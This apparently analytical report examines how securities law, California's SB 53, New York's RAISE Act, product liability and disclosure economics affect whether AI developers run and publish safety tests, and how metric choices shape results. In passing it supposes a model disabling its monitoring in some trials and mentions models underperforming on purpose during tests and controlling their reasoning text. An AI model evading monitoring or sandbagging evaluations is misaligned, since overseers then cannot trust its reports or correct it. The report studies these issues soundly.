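Vaguer statements are safer still, because courts call a claim "puffery" when it is too general for a reasonable investor to rely on, such as "we take safety extremely seriously". Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), partners at the law firm Cooley, tell companies in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* that courts often treat generalised statements about safety as puffery. They recommend using plain, nontechnical language in public statements and searching them for words such as "all" and "fully". A developer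 that followed this advice closely would tell its readers less. But the lawyers also recommend documenting the factual basis for each AI claim before making it, which gives developers a reason to run tests. The article shows what some corporate lawyers advise, but it does not establish that any developer reworded a system card as a result.

### Bad results that could be chance

Many safety tests are small, so a developer can often say that a bad result might be chance. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011) makes that a risky reason to omit the result. According to the investors who sued, Matrixx made about 70% of its sales from the cold remedy Zicam, and from 1999 researchers told the company about patients who lost their sense of smell after using it. By September 2003, one doctor had observed ten such patients. In October, Matrixx told investors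 that Zicam was "poised for growth". In November, it warned them that product-liability claims could hurt the business, without mentioning that two people had already sued.

Matrixx argued that it had no duty to disclose the adverse reports because there were too few to be statistically significant. The Court refused to make statistical significance the test, since reasonable investors may care about weaker evidence. In a passage quoted by the trade publication Pink Sheet, the Court added that adverse reports alone are not enough, and that the "something more" can come from their source, content and context. The Court let the suit proceed without deciding whether the allegations were true.

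Matrixx's reassurances were central to the decision. Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Rejects Statistical Significance as Bright Line Test for Materiality* highlights a press release suggesting that studies had shown Zicam did not cause loss of smell, when Matrixx had run no such studies.

Suppose an AI developer's new model disables its monitoring in three of 100 trials, and the old one did so in one of 100. The difference could easily be due to chance. But if the company had told investors that the new model was no worse, it could not assume that the three cases were immaterial, particularly if the model was its main product. The company would also be unwise to warn that the model "may" disable monitoring without saying that it already had.

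A cautious lawyer could also use a sentence from *Matrixx* to argue for saying less. Proskauer's *Supreme Court Rejects Bright Lines Materiality Test* quotes the Court's remark that "companies can control what they have to disclose" by controlling what they tell the market.

### "Level 4" and "fully driverless" in Shamoon v. GM

*Shamoon v. General Motors*, a shareholder suit over GM's self-driving subsidiary Cruise, tests how these rules apply to claims about an AI product. In October 2023 a Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. It stopped, then drove on and dragged her about 20 feet. Investors sued over the company's earlier claims about the technology and over Cruise's account of the accident.

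Judge Shalina Kumar ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss in March 2025, in an opinion that FindLaw publishes as *In re General Motors Company Securities Litigation*. At that stage she had to assume that the investors' factual allegations were true.

| Claim about Cruise's cars | Could investors proceed? | Judge's reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Level 4" autonomy | Yes, against Cruise and two of its executives | The cars plausibly fell short of a published engineering definition |
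| "Fully driverless" | No | The companies had consistently used it to mean no safety driver in the car |
| "Human out of the loop" | No | Plausibly false, but too little to show that the speaker knew |
| "Safer than a human driver" | No | The complaint gave no comparable facts about human drivers |

"Level 4", a rating on a scale published by an engineering society, requires a car to do all the driving within its intended conditions and to bring itself to a safe stop when something goes wrong. The investors alleged that Cruise's remote staff had directed the cars 2–4% of the time and that the cars often stalled in traffic, so the judge could compare each allegation with the definition.

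Pao and colleagues conclude that a technical term can turn puffery into a testable claim. That is true of "Level 4", but Kumar did not treat "fully driverless" as puffery. She found it accurate in the sense investors would have understood, because the companies had explained what they meant by it and Cruise had disclosed its use of remote operators. That disclosure helped the defence, so a developer could reasonably conclude that it should define its terms, whereas Pao and colleagues would have it choose less technical ones.

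The ruling on "safer than a human driver" gives developers a less healthy incentive, because a company that claims to beat a baseline without publishing it may be harder to sue than one that publishes both the baseline and its own figure. The investors had plenty of examples of erratic driving but no evidence that people drove better.

Kumar let the claim proceed against Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and its chief operating officer. Both had received risk assessments and monthly reports on how often remote staff intervened, and she inferred from this that they had at least recklessly disregarded the truth about "Level 4". She dismissed the same claim against GM's executives because the investors had not shown that those executives received such detailed information.

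After the accident, Cruise gave journalists a video that ended before the dragging and told them the car had stopped on impact. It gave some regulators the full account but withheld the full video from others. Kumar considered what the regulators had received, but she relied more heavily on an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which found that Vogt had insisted on approving everything that went to the media. Pao and colleagues instead write that the court used the regulatory record as a benchmark for Cruise's public statements. Kumar also held that statements to journalists could support a securities claim because analysts would use them to value GM. A listed developer's system card might support a claim for the same reason.

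Kumar dismissed the remaining claims against GM and its officers in February 2026, according to *GM Wins Motion for Reconsideration, Securing Full Dismissal of Securities Class Action* (2026) by Paul, Weiss, which represented GM. Law360's *Shamoon, et al v. General Motors Company et al* records that investors were asking her in June to certify a class. No jury had decided by then whether "Level 4" was false.

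### What California and New York require

Securities law leaves a company fairly free to choose which subjects it discusses. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, limits that freedom. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. With each new model, they must publish a transparency report that summarises their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report. Developers may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details, but they must justify the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted version for five years. They give the state, in confidence,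 their incident reports and their assessments of models used internally.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they are following their own framework. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Large developers face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state attorney general can seek. The maximum is 0.2% of the revenue at which a developer counts as large. Amendments to the bill cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption, according to a California Legislature analysis.

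SB 53 requires a summary of results but lets developers choose which tests to run and how to score them. It also limits catastrophic risk to the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage, through such things as weapons assistance or a model escaping control. The self-harm scores that the Raines quoted fall outside this definition, so OpenAI could stop publishing them without breaking the law.

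A commenter on the forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that the ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. This is plausible for interviews and blog posts, which SB 53 doesn't require, but less so for large developers' transparency reports, because leaving out the required summary is itself a violation.

New York has adopted a similar law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The original was signed on 19 December 2025 and the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act prohibits false or misleading statements, and developers will have to publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for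 Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul announced maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

There has been little enforcement of either law so far. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. In June 2026, Pao and colleagues reviewed enforcement over AI claims. Their examples came from securities suits and federal agencies, and they described no action under SB 53. The states that sued OpenAI later that year mainly challenged its safety claims to consumers. It is therefore unknown how a court would apply the good-faith exemption to a selectively reported test.

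### The duty to warn

The main issue in a product-liability case is how dangerous the product is, whatever the company told its shareholders. A person who sues for failure to warn typically argues that the manufacturer knew or should have known of a hazard, that users would not have recognised it, and that an adequate warning would have prevented the injury. The details vary by state, and courts have not settled whether a chatbot counts as a product.

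A failure rate can help to prove that a company knew about a risk, whether or not the company published it. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), in *USA Trends and Developments*, describe hypothetical trials in which discovery has brought out test data, design debates and early drafts of safety wording. In one, a company's internal metrics show that people use its app less when safety features are visible, and the plaintiffs argue that the company buried those features to keep users. All three are BakerHostetler lawyers writing about how companies can manage such risks, so their invented cases are evidence of what defence lawyers expect juries to dislike.

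Publication can also help a developer that is sued. A developer that tested for a hazard and reported a bad result can argue that it behaved responsibly and hid nothing. This argument may matter most when a plaintiff seeks punitive damages, which generally require something worse than carelessness.

The result might also count as a warning, but only if it reached the people at risk before the harm, in terms they could understand. OpenAI published its 73.5% score for long conversations about four months after Adam Raine died, too late to warn him or his parents. Even if OpenAI had published it earlier, a figure deep in a system card would probably have helped a teenager less than a message on the screen. The card is a more plausible warning to a business that builds its own service on the model and has engineers who can read the card. A clear warning still may not excuse a dangerous design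 if the company could feasibly have made a safer one.

### How published practice becomes a standard

In a negligence case, a court considers what a reasonably careful company would have done, and the industry's usual practice is evidence of that, but not conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tugboat owner liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug operators had not yet installed radios, but Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

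This is the legal basis for much of the precedent effect. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish results from simulated long conversations about self-harm. Someone who sued a third developer over a suicide could cite those tests to argue that the developer should have run them too. The published scores would be less useful as a standard than the practice of testing, because developers use different prompts and scoring rules. A developer that only followed its competitors' practice could cite custom in its defence, though after *The T.J. Hooper* that defence could fail.

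Legislators can turn custom into law more directly. In SB 53, the California Legislature noted that publishing safety frameworks was already an "industry best practice" among the major developers, and made it compulsory. It also required developers to explain in their frameworks how they incorporate best practices that the industry agrees on.

SB 53 goes further by penalising a large developer that fails to follow its own framework. The attorney general can more easily enforce a promise to withhold a model above a stated risk threshold than a promise of "appropriate safeguards". A developer can loosen its promise later, but it must publish any material change and its reasons within 30 days.

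Anthropic keeps its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy separate from the framework that covers its legal obligations. This may limit how many of its voluntary promises California can enforce directly, though a misleading statement about the policy could still violate the broader ban on misleading claims about managing catastrophic risk. It is not known whether Anthropic separated the two to limit enforcement.

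### One bad result, reported four ways

Suppose a large, listed developer finds that its chatbot gives dangerous advice in 14 of 200 long conversations about medical emergencies, but in only two of 200 single questions. The table compares four ways of reporting these results, assuming every figure is accurate. A false figure would increase the developer's legal exposure in every column. The last column assumes the same results came from a test of catastrophic risk, because SB 53 would not otherwise apply.

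| Wording | Investors (Rule 10b-5) | Injured users | California (SB 53) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dangerous advice in 14 of 200 long conversations (7%) and 2 of 200 single questions (1%)" | Low | Proves knowledge, but supports a defence that the company tested and disclosed | Low; helps to meet the duty to summarise results |
| "Safe advice in 99% of tests", citing only the single questions | High; a likely half-truth | Internal records could prove both knowledge and concealment | High; probably misleading, with a penalty of up to $1 million |
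| "We take medical safety extremely seriously" | Low; probably puffery | Gives no warning of the hazard | Does not meet the duty to summarise results |
| No mention of the subject | Low; a pure omission, though Section 11 may cover it if the rules required disclosure | Gives no warning, and discovery may still reveal the result | May break the duty to summarise results |

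## Deciding whether to run a test and whether to publish it

Before outsiders see a safety result, the developer has to decide to run the test and to publish the result. Economists have modelled both decisions since the early 1980s, usually for sellers of ordinary goods. Their models help to work out when legal risk would discourage a company from publishing results and when it would discourage testing in the first place, but they are not evidence of what AI developers do.

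### Why silence can give a bad result away

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) asked what a seller will reveal if he is allowed to stay silent but not to lie. Suppose he sells a box that could hold anything from zero to 100 apples, and buyers know that he has counted them. If he says "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he could have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they should conclude that the box is empty. He therefore does best to state the exact number. Grossman showed that this holds even for a monopolist who will never deal with the same customers again.

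Economists call this result unravelling. The seller with the best product discloses its quality so that buyers don't assume it is only average. The average quality among the remaining silent sellers then falls, so the next best seller gains by disclosing too. This continues until only the seller with the worst product has nothing to gain from disclosure.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. The buyer's best policy is "extreme skepticism", or assuming that the salesman withholds only very unfavourable facts. Milgrom's result requires that communication is free and that the buyer can detect when something is missing.

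If unravelling worked perfectly for AI, a law against false statements would be enough, and California would not have needed to make large developers summarise their catastrophic risk results. But the conditions for unravelling are hard to meet. Grossman also required that someone can cheaply check the claim afterwards, which excludes a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world. A developer's claim that its new model is its safest yet is hard to check for much the same reason.

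### A worked example

Suppose every developer has tested how often its chatbot gives dangerous advice, and everyone knows this. Failure rates are spread evenly from 0 to 10%. Each percentage point that the public believes costs a developer $10m in lost business, so a developer that people think fails 7% of the time loses $70m. (All the figures are invented.)

If publishing is free and every developer stays silent, the public assumes the average rate of 5%, and each developer loses $50m. Any developer with a rate below 5% would lose less by publishing. Once those developers publish, the silent ones have rates between 5% and 10%, with an average of 7.5%, so those below 7.5% publish too. The average for the rest rises to 8.75%, and the process continues until the public assumes that a silent developer has a rate of 10%.

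Now suppose publication adds $20m of expected legal cost, perhaps because it creates a one-in-ten chance of a $200m judgment that the developer would otherwise have escaped. Let t be the highest rate that any developer publishes. The silent developers then lie between t and 10%, with an average of (t + 10)/2. A developer exactly at t must lose the same amount either way, in millions of dollars:

10t + 20 = 10 × (t + 10)/2

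The solution is t = 6. A developer whose result is 6% loses $80m if it publishes ($60m in business and $20m in legal costs) and the same amount if it doesn't, because the public takes silence to mean 8%. A developer at 3% publishes, because it loses only $50m by doing so. A developer at 9% would lose $110m by publishing, so it hides its result and loses $80m.

According to Richardson's *Discretionary Disclosure* (2001), Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that when the fixed cost of disclosure is higher, news must be better before a company will release it. Verrecchia later found that companies will release less favourable news when the information is more precise, because withholding it hurts them more. By that reasoning, a developer could more easily leave out a result from 50 simulated conversations than one from 5,000.

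Legal risk can also suppress good results. If publishing brings $50m in legal costs, even a developer with a perfect score gains nothing from it, because it would lose the same amount by staying silent and letting people assume 5%.

A penalty for hiding a result encourages developers to publish. If the legal cost of publishing stays at $20m but any developer that conceals a result expects a $20m penalty, the two amounts cancel out and unravelling resumes. The developer at 6% still loses $80m by publishing but would now lose $100m by hiding. Only the difference between the two legal costs affects the decision to publish, as the last row of the table illustrates.

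| Legal cost of publishing | Penalty for hiding | Who publishes | Rate the public infers from silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Everyone | 10% |
| $20m | None | Developers at or below 6% | 8% |
| $50m | None | Nobody | 5% |
| $20m | $20m | Everyone | 10% |
| $50m | $20m | Developers at or below 4% | 7% |

A lawmaker who wants developers to publish more could therefore make publishing legally safer or make hiding results legally riskier. In this example, cutting the expected legal costs of publishing by a dollar has the same effect on who publishes as raising the expected legal costs of hiding by a dollar, though developers would prefer the cut.

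### Penalties that depend on what the company hid

In practice, a company is unlikely to be penalised for hiding good news. *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) models a company whose value can fall without outsiders noticing. The company has to pay to prove good news, can release bad news for free, and risks a costly lawsuit if hidden bad news comes out. One of the paper's examples is GlaxoSmithKline, which agreed in 2012 to plead guilty and pay $3 billion over withheld information about the heart risks of its diabetes drug Avandia.

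Investors expect companies facing litigation risk to admit bad news, so they take silence as a mildly good sign. A company that is doing fairly well can then stay silent and save the cost of proving it. Marinovic and Varas conclude that litigation risk brings out some bad news but "crowds out" good news.

The same thing happens in the example if the penalty applies only to hidden rates above 6%. Suppose the expected penalty is $80m, just enough to make even the developer at 10% publish. The public can then infer that a silent developer is at 6% or better. If publishing still costs $20m, the new cutoff t satisfies 10t + 20 = 10 × (t + 6)/2, which gives t = 2. Developers below 2% publish to show their low rates, those above 6% publish to avoid the penalty, and those in between stay silent and are assumed to be at 4%. Without the penalty, everyone in that middle group would have published.

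The public sees 60% of the results in both cases, but with the penalty it sees all the worst ones, which is probably better for safety. Marinovic and Varas also think a harsh legal environment can inform a market cheaply, because companies with decent news don't have to spend money proving it.

If the penalty were smaller, some of the worst developers would remain among those that publish nothing. In Marinovic and Varas's model, too, companies release bad news only some of the time. If they always released it, investors would treat silence as proof that a company was doing well, and a company in trouble could raise its share price by staying silent.

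They also studied a product with a fixed lifespan, such as a patented drug, and found that companies tend to delay bad news until near the end of that lifespan. AI models have short commercial lives, and the score that the Raines quoted for GPT-4o appeared in its successor's system card. That timing fits the prediction, but it also fits the simpler explanation that OpenAI wanted an old model to compare with the new one.

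The assumption that matters most for AI is that a company can avoid a lawsuit by admitting bad news. Marinovic and Varas acknowledge that researchers disagree about whether this is true even for shareholder suits. It fits claims by injured users less well, because they can quote an admission as evidence that the developer knew of the danger. If publishing a bad rate cost $60m in the example instead of $20m, a developer at 10% would rather risk the $80m penalty than publish.

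The way a court calculates damages also affects disclosure. Dye (2015), in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, studied a seller who must compensate buyers in proportion to how much they overpaid because he hid information. Dye found that, over a wide range, higher damages lead to less disclosure.

Part of the reason is that such damages grow with the benefit of staying silent. If silence saves a seller $20m and he expects to pay back half, he still comes out $10m ahead. Silence is profitable at any scale as long as he expects to pay back less than he gained. Buyers also pay more for a silent seller's products because they know they may be compensated, which makes silence more attractive. This second effect occurs only if the people who set the price also collect the damages. It could apply to damages paid to an AI company's shareholders, but not to a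 fine paid to California or damages paid to a bereaved family.

### When readers cannot interpret silence

The analysis so far has assumed the public knows that every developer has a result. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, tried to explain why managers withhold facts that competitors could not use, such as earnings forecasts. Later economists took up his explanation that investors cannot tell whether a silent manager is hiding something or has nothing to report.

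For example, suppose that 100 of 200 developers have run the test, outsiders can't tell which ones, and publishing is again free. The tested developers now publish only if their rate is below about 5.9%. About 41 of them have worse rates, averaging 7.9%, and don't publish. The 100 untested developers average 5%, which brings the average for all the silent developers to 5.9%, so none of the tested developers in that group would gain by publishing. The developer at 10% loses about $59m instead of $100m. The untested developers bear part of the loss, because the public assumes they average 5.9% rather than 5%.

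AI system cards leave a lot of room for this kind of cover. Readers expect results on biological weapons and cyberattacks from a leading developer and would notice if a whole chapter were missing. They are much less likely to notice the absence of a test they have never heard of. After OpenAI published scores on emotional reliance in 2025, it became easier to ask why another company's card has none. Before then, readers could infer very little from the absence of such scores.

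Some readers also don't think about what is missing. Suppose every developer has run the test and publishing is free, but half the public assumes that a silent developer has the average rate of 5%, whichever developers stay silent. The other half, like Grossman's buyers, reasons correctly about who stays silent. Developers with rates above about 6.7% then do better by not publishing, so a third of the results go unpublished. The careful readers infer a rate of 8.3% from silence, and the average of 8.3% and 5% is about 6.7%, so a developer with that rate is indifferent between publishing and staying silent.

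### Choosing not to know

A developer can also decline to run the test. A duty to publish can encourage strategic ignorance, in which people avoid information because having it would hurt them.

Suppose the law requires every developer that has a result to publish it, and publishing still carries the $20m legal cost. Before testing, a developer expects its rate to be 5%, which would cost it $50m in business, so it expects to lose $70m in total if it tests. If it doesn't test, everyone knows that it has no result, because the law would have made it publish one. The public then assumes the average rate, and the developer loses $50m. So it will test only if what it learns has some other value to it of more than $20m plus the cost of the test.

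Under a voluntary rule the hurdle is lower. Suppose outsiders can see that a developer has tested but cannot make it publish. It has a 60% chance of a rate at or below 6%. Those rates average 3%, so it would publish and lose $30m in business plus $20m in legal costs. It has a 40% chance of something worse, in which case it would keep quiet and lose $80m. The expected loss is 0.6 × $50m + 0.4 × $80m, or $62m, so the information need only be worth $12m. If outsiders can't even see whether it tested, the hurdle disappears, since the developer can put a bad result in a drawer and look exactly like a company that never ran the test. (This leaves out the possibility that the drawer is opened in discovery.)

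Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, showed that compulsory disclosure can reduce testing even when publication carries no legal cost. In the example of the 200 developers, a developer that tests under a voluntary rule has a 59% chance of finding a rate below 5.9%, and publishing such a rate saves it $29m on average. If the rate is higher, it stays silent and is no worse off than before, so the test is worth about $17m to its reputation. Under a compulsory rule, it must publish bad results too, and the expected losses from those offset the expected savings from good ones, so the test is worth nothing to its reputation on average.

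In Polinsky and Shavell's model, companies that must disclose their test results still gain something from testing, because they can adjust their prices once they know how risky a product is. When demand falls linearly as price rises, that gain is exactly half of what the information is worth to society, so companies test too little. Letting them hide bad results gives them another reason to test, which may partly correct the shortfall.

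Either compulsory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, and Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple condition that determines which. Compulsory disclosure lets buyers see companies' bad results and keeps buyers from being unduly suspicious of companies that have no results. Voluntary disclosure leads companies to test more, and so to publish more good results.

That last benefit is limited for AI safety. The extra tests reassure customers who would otherwise have been too cautious, but developers don't publish the extra bad results. Someone who mainly wants warnings about dangerous models therefore gains little from the additional testing, unless developers act on what they find.

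The voluntary and compulsory rules differ most when testing is free, a case that Matthews and Postlewaite (1984) examined in *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure*. In the example, a free test that outsiders can't observe is always worth running under a voluntary rule. Everybody knows this, so nobody believes a developer that claims not to know its rate, and developers disclose as they would if all were known to have tested. With the $20m legal cost, the public would see every rate up to 6% under the voluntary rule but none under the compulsory rule, because nobody would test.

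Economists disagree about whether sellers should be free to hide results. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that voluntary disclosure leads people to gather too much information, and that requiring sellers to disclose it is desirable. He distinguished foreknowledge from information that can raise the value of the thing being sold. A company that tests a finished model only to get a flattering number for its launch gains little more than foreknowledge, so society loses little if the company skips the test. Society loses more if a company skips a test that would have led to a safer model.

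### What the developer already suspects

The $50m loss from staying ignorant depends on the developer knowing no more than the public before it runs the test. In practice, developers have usually watched a model for months during training and have some idea of where it is weak. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* studies this problem for owners selling assets. It finds that if owners know more than buyers before investigating, compulsory disclosure no longer gives the ideal outcome reported in earlier research.

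Suppose each developer can tell beforehand only whether its failure rate is above or below 5%. Developers must publish the results of any test they run, and publication still costs $20m. A developer in the better half expects a rate of 2.5%, so it expects testing and publishing to cost $45m. One in the worse half expects a rate of 7.5% and a cost of $95m. The better half tests and the worse half doesn't. The public works this out and assumes that untested developers fail 7.5% of the time, which costs each untested developer $75m. This is more than the original $50m but less than the $95m it would expect to lose by testing.

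A duty to publish results discourages testing, but developers who privately expect their models to do well will still run some tests. Developers who expect poor results won't, so the models that most need testing go untested. The public at least learns to distrust those models, provided it notices which tests are missing.

A duty to publish also requires proof that a result exists. Polinsky and Shavell assume that a private auditor could not certify that a company has no result, whereas the state might uncover a hidden one because it can compel testimony and issue subpoenas. This is harder with AI developers than with makers of most products, because their engineers run many informal checks during training. If the law counted every spreadsheet as a result, a cautious company might tell its engineers to stop making them. If it counted only formal evaluations, the company could avoid the duty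 by keeping its checks informal.

### Reasons to test anyway

Not testing also carries legal risk, since people can sue over a missing test, as the Raines did over long conversations. If the developer in the example expected $15m of liability for not testing, its loss from ignorance would rise from $50m to $65m, and the information would have to be worth only $5m to justify a compulsory disclosure.

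Lawsuits over a missing test are easier to win when competitors already run that test, so the fear of being sued encourages companies to run familiar tests more than it encourages them to look for dangers that nobody has thought of.

Regulators who require tests directly have a similar difficulty. Polinsky and Shavell note that US rules make bicycle manufacturers test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but they don't have to test for longer or measure how toxic the smoke is.

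Polinsky and Shavell also considered how liability affects disclosure, and their conclusions do not change under negligence. But they assume that courts know exactly how much care is optimal and that every company takes that much care, so no company is ever found liable. The suits against AI developers arise because people disagree about how much care was enough.

Under strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it was careful, they find that compulsory disclosure makes no difference. Customers don't need to know the risk because they know they will receive full compensation. The company wants to know the risk anyway, so that it can estimate its costs. If customers can also protect themselves, the company has a reason to publish bad news, as a drug maker might warn patients to take a pill with food. This reasoning is persuasive for a chatbot that damages a customer's files,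 but much less so for a suicide or a biological attack, where money cannot make the victims whole and the damages could exceed everything the developer owns.

Developers' strongest reason to test is probably that they can fix the problems they find. Polinsky and Shavell leave out this reason by assuming that companies choose their level of care before they learn how harmful the product is. AI developers can retrain a model or add safeguards before release. OpenAI reported large improvements on its mental health tests within two months of the August 2025 model.

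Suppose the developer in the example can use testing to halve its failure rate before release, and must publish the final figure. It now expects a rate of 2.5% and a loss of $45m, including the $20m legal cost. Not testing would cost it $50m, so it will test if the test and repairs together cost less than $5m. Fewer failures should also mean fewer injuries and lawsuits, which would strengthen the case for testing. The case is weaker if the developer must also publish the original rate, or if it doesn't know how to fix the problem. Developers may not know how to fix some alignment failures, which are also the failures outsiders would most want to hear about.

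No one has established that any AI developer skipped a safety test because it feared the result. Developers also have less drastic options, because they can usually decide what a test measures. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, analysed sellers who choose both the test and whether to disclose the result, and concluded that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate. A developer that publishes only a pass tells the public that its model met some standard, without giving critics a failure rate to quote.

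## Choosing and defining the metric

After a developer decides to run a safety test, its evaluation team has to turn a general worry, such as whether a chatbot helps stalkers, into a number. This takes about ten choices, and the same model can look safe or dangerous depending on what the team chooses. A developer engages in strategic metric selection when it makes these choices based on the consequences for itself rather than on what readers can learn from the number.

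| Choice | More useful to readers | Usually less risky to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Serious harms that few people have studied | Familiar harms that the model handles well |
| Test cases | Hard and ordinary cases, reported separately | Mostly ordinary cases |
| Length | Whole conversations | Single replies |
| Effort to draw out the behaviour | Heavy, with the method described | Light |
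| Safeguards | Both off and on | On only |
| Scoring rule | Counts partial and concealed failures | Counts only blatant ones |
| Denominator | Occasions when the harm could have happened | The largest total available |
| Comparison | The previous model and the best alternative | A much worse older model |
| Pass threshold | A number fixed before the test | A judgment made afterwards |
| Form | A count and a total | A general statement |

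The last column covers only the risk from the published figure. A flattering figure can expose the developer to more liability later if it is a half-truth or if discovery turns up a worse one, so the two columns conflict less than they seem to. Developers also have ordinary reasons for most of these choices, including cost. The calculations below show how a choice changes a number. They do not explain any company's actual score.

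### Behaviour and test cases

Readers learn most from tests of harms that nobody understands well yet, while a developer can expect its best scores on tests of familiar ones, such as whether the model will explain how to build a bomb. Sometimes no test exists for a property that matters to safety. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than any later model. This matters because developers read that reasoning to catch misbehaviour. Nobody knew about this control when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures it did not exist. Once a test is public, the developer's interests move closer to its readers', because outsiders will probably run the test anyway and the developer would rather learn the result first.

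The team then picks its test cases. Suppose a model fails 20% of hard cases and 0.1% of ordinary ones. A test of 1,000 hard cases gives a failure rate of about 20%, but a test of 100 hard cases and 900 ordinary ones gives about 2%. Hard cases are better for finding faults, and ordinary ones for estimating how often users will meet them. Reporting the two groups separately serves both purposes. It also protects the developer, because a critic can't easily present the 20% as the rate in everyday use.

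The choice of cases also affects how large an improvement looks. OpenAI wrote in its October 2025 addendum that its update to ChatGPT had cut unsatisfactory replies to people in distress by 65–80%. On the deliberately hard cases in the same document, failures fell by 90% where users showed signs of delusions or mania, but by only 44% in the category "self-harm/instructions". OpenAI did not say in the addendum which conversations the 65–80% figure covers.

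### Single replies and whole conversations

A model that replies safely 99% of the time will give an unsafe reply in about one of every four 30-turn conversations, if every reply carries the same independent 1% risk. The chance that all 30 replies are safe is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%.

Real replies are not independent, and this can change the answer a great deal. At a 1% failure rate, 1,000 conversations of 30 turns contain 300 unsafe replies. If those replies fall in 300 different conversations, 70% of the conversations are entirely safe. If they all fall in ten conversations that go wrong from beginning to end, 99% are. Nobody can tell from the 99% score for single replies which of these is closer to the truth, so the team has to score whole conversations. (The 74% happens to resemble the 73.5% that the Raines quoted for GPT-4o, but that score came from a different and harder set of prompts.)

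Scores for single requests and for conversations can also move in different directions, as can scores for different topics, and a single average would hide these differences. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports that the model gave slightly fewer harmless responses to single requests than Opus 5, mainly because of questions about illegal substances. In longer conversations, it did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations.

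Testing single replies is cheaper than testing whole conversations and usually gives a better score. But if people talk to a product for hours, the Raine suit gives its developer a self-interested reason to test whole conversations.

### How hard the testers try

In AI evaluation, elicitation means drawing a behaviour out of a model, for example by giving it better tools, rewording the request or trying again. Suppose a model writes a working cyberattack in 2% of attempts. A team that tries each task once will report a 2% success rate, but an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts has a 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, chance of succeeding at least once. The 2% figure is useful for comparing models but understates what a patient attacker could do.

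Safety training can also make a model's capabilities harder to measure, because a refusal to do a dangerous task reveals little about whether the model could do it. Anthropic therefore runs some tests on a "helpful-only" version without the usual safety training. A model might also underperform on purpose. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on elicitation, and its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks includes a section on test awareness and deliberate underperformance.

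A team that puts less effort into testing gets a lower, less alarming figure, but that figure stands only until an outsider tries harder and publishes a higher one. The developer also needs a realistic estimate if it uses the result to decide how strong its safeguards must be. When the result doesn't affect the release, the developer gains little from a high number, so its interests differ more from the reader's. In either case, readers need to know how many attempts the testers made, how long they spent and which tools the model had.

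### Results with and without safeguards

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), written for the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, argues that developers should publish test results from both before and after they apply safeguards. Tests without safeguards indicate how much harm the model could do if somebody broke through its protections, retrained it or stole it. Tests with safeguards indicate whether the protections work. A model might pass the tests with safeguards only because it knows too little to be dangerous, in which case the same safeguards could fail on a more capable successor.

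They illustrated this with four models. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated each model's knowledge from chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger a refusal. They then turned those questions into realistic requests from someone building a chemical weapon and recorded how often each model complied.

| Model | Correct answers on chemistry | Compliance with dangerous requests |
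|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 have similar results in the first column, and o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro have similar results in the second. A reader needs both columns to see that GPT-4o combined high knowledge with weak refusals. Only GPT-4o exceeded both of Bowen and colleagues' cut-offs, 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, but they say that these are arbitrary. Their knowledge test is also a proxy for testing the model without its safeguards. The comparison is better evidence for reporting both numbers, as they recommend, than for a conclusion about any of the four models, all of which are now old.

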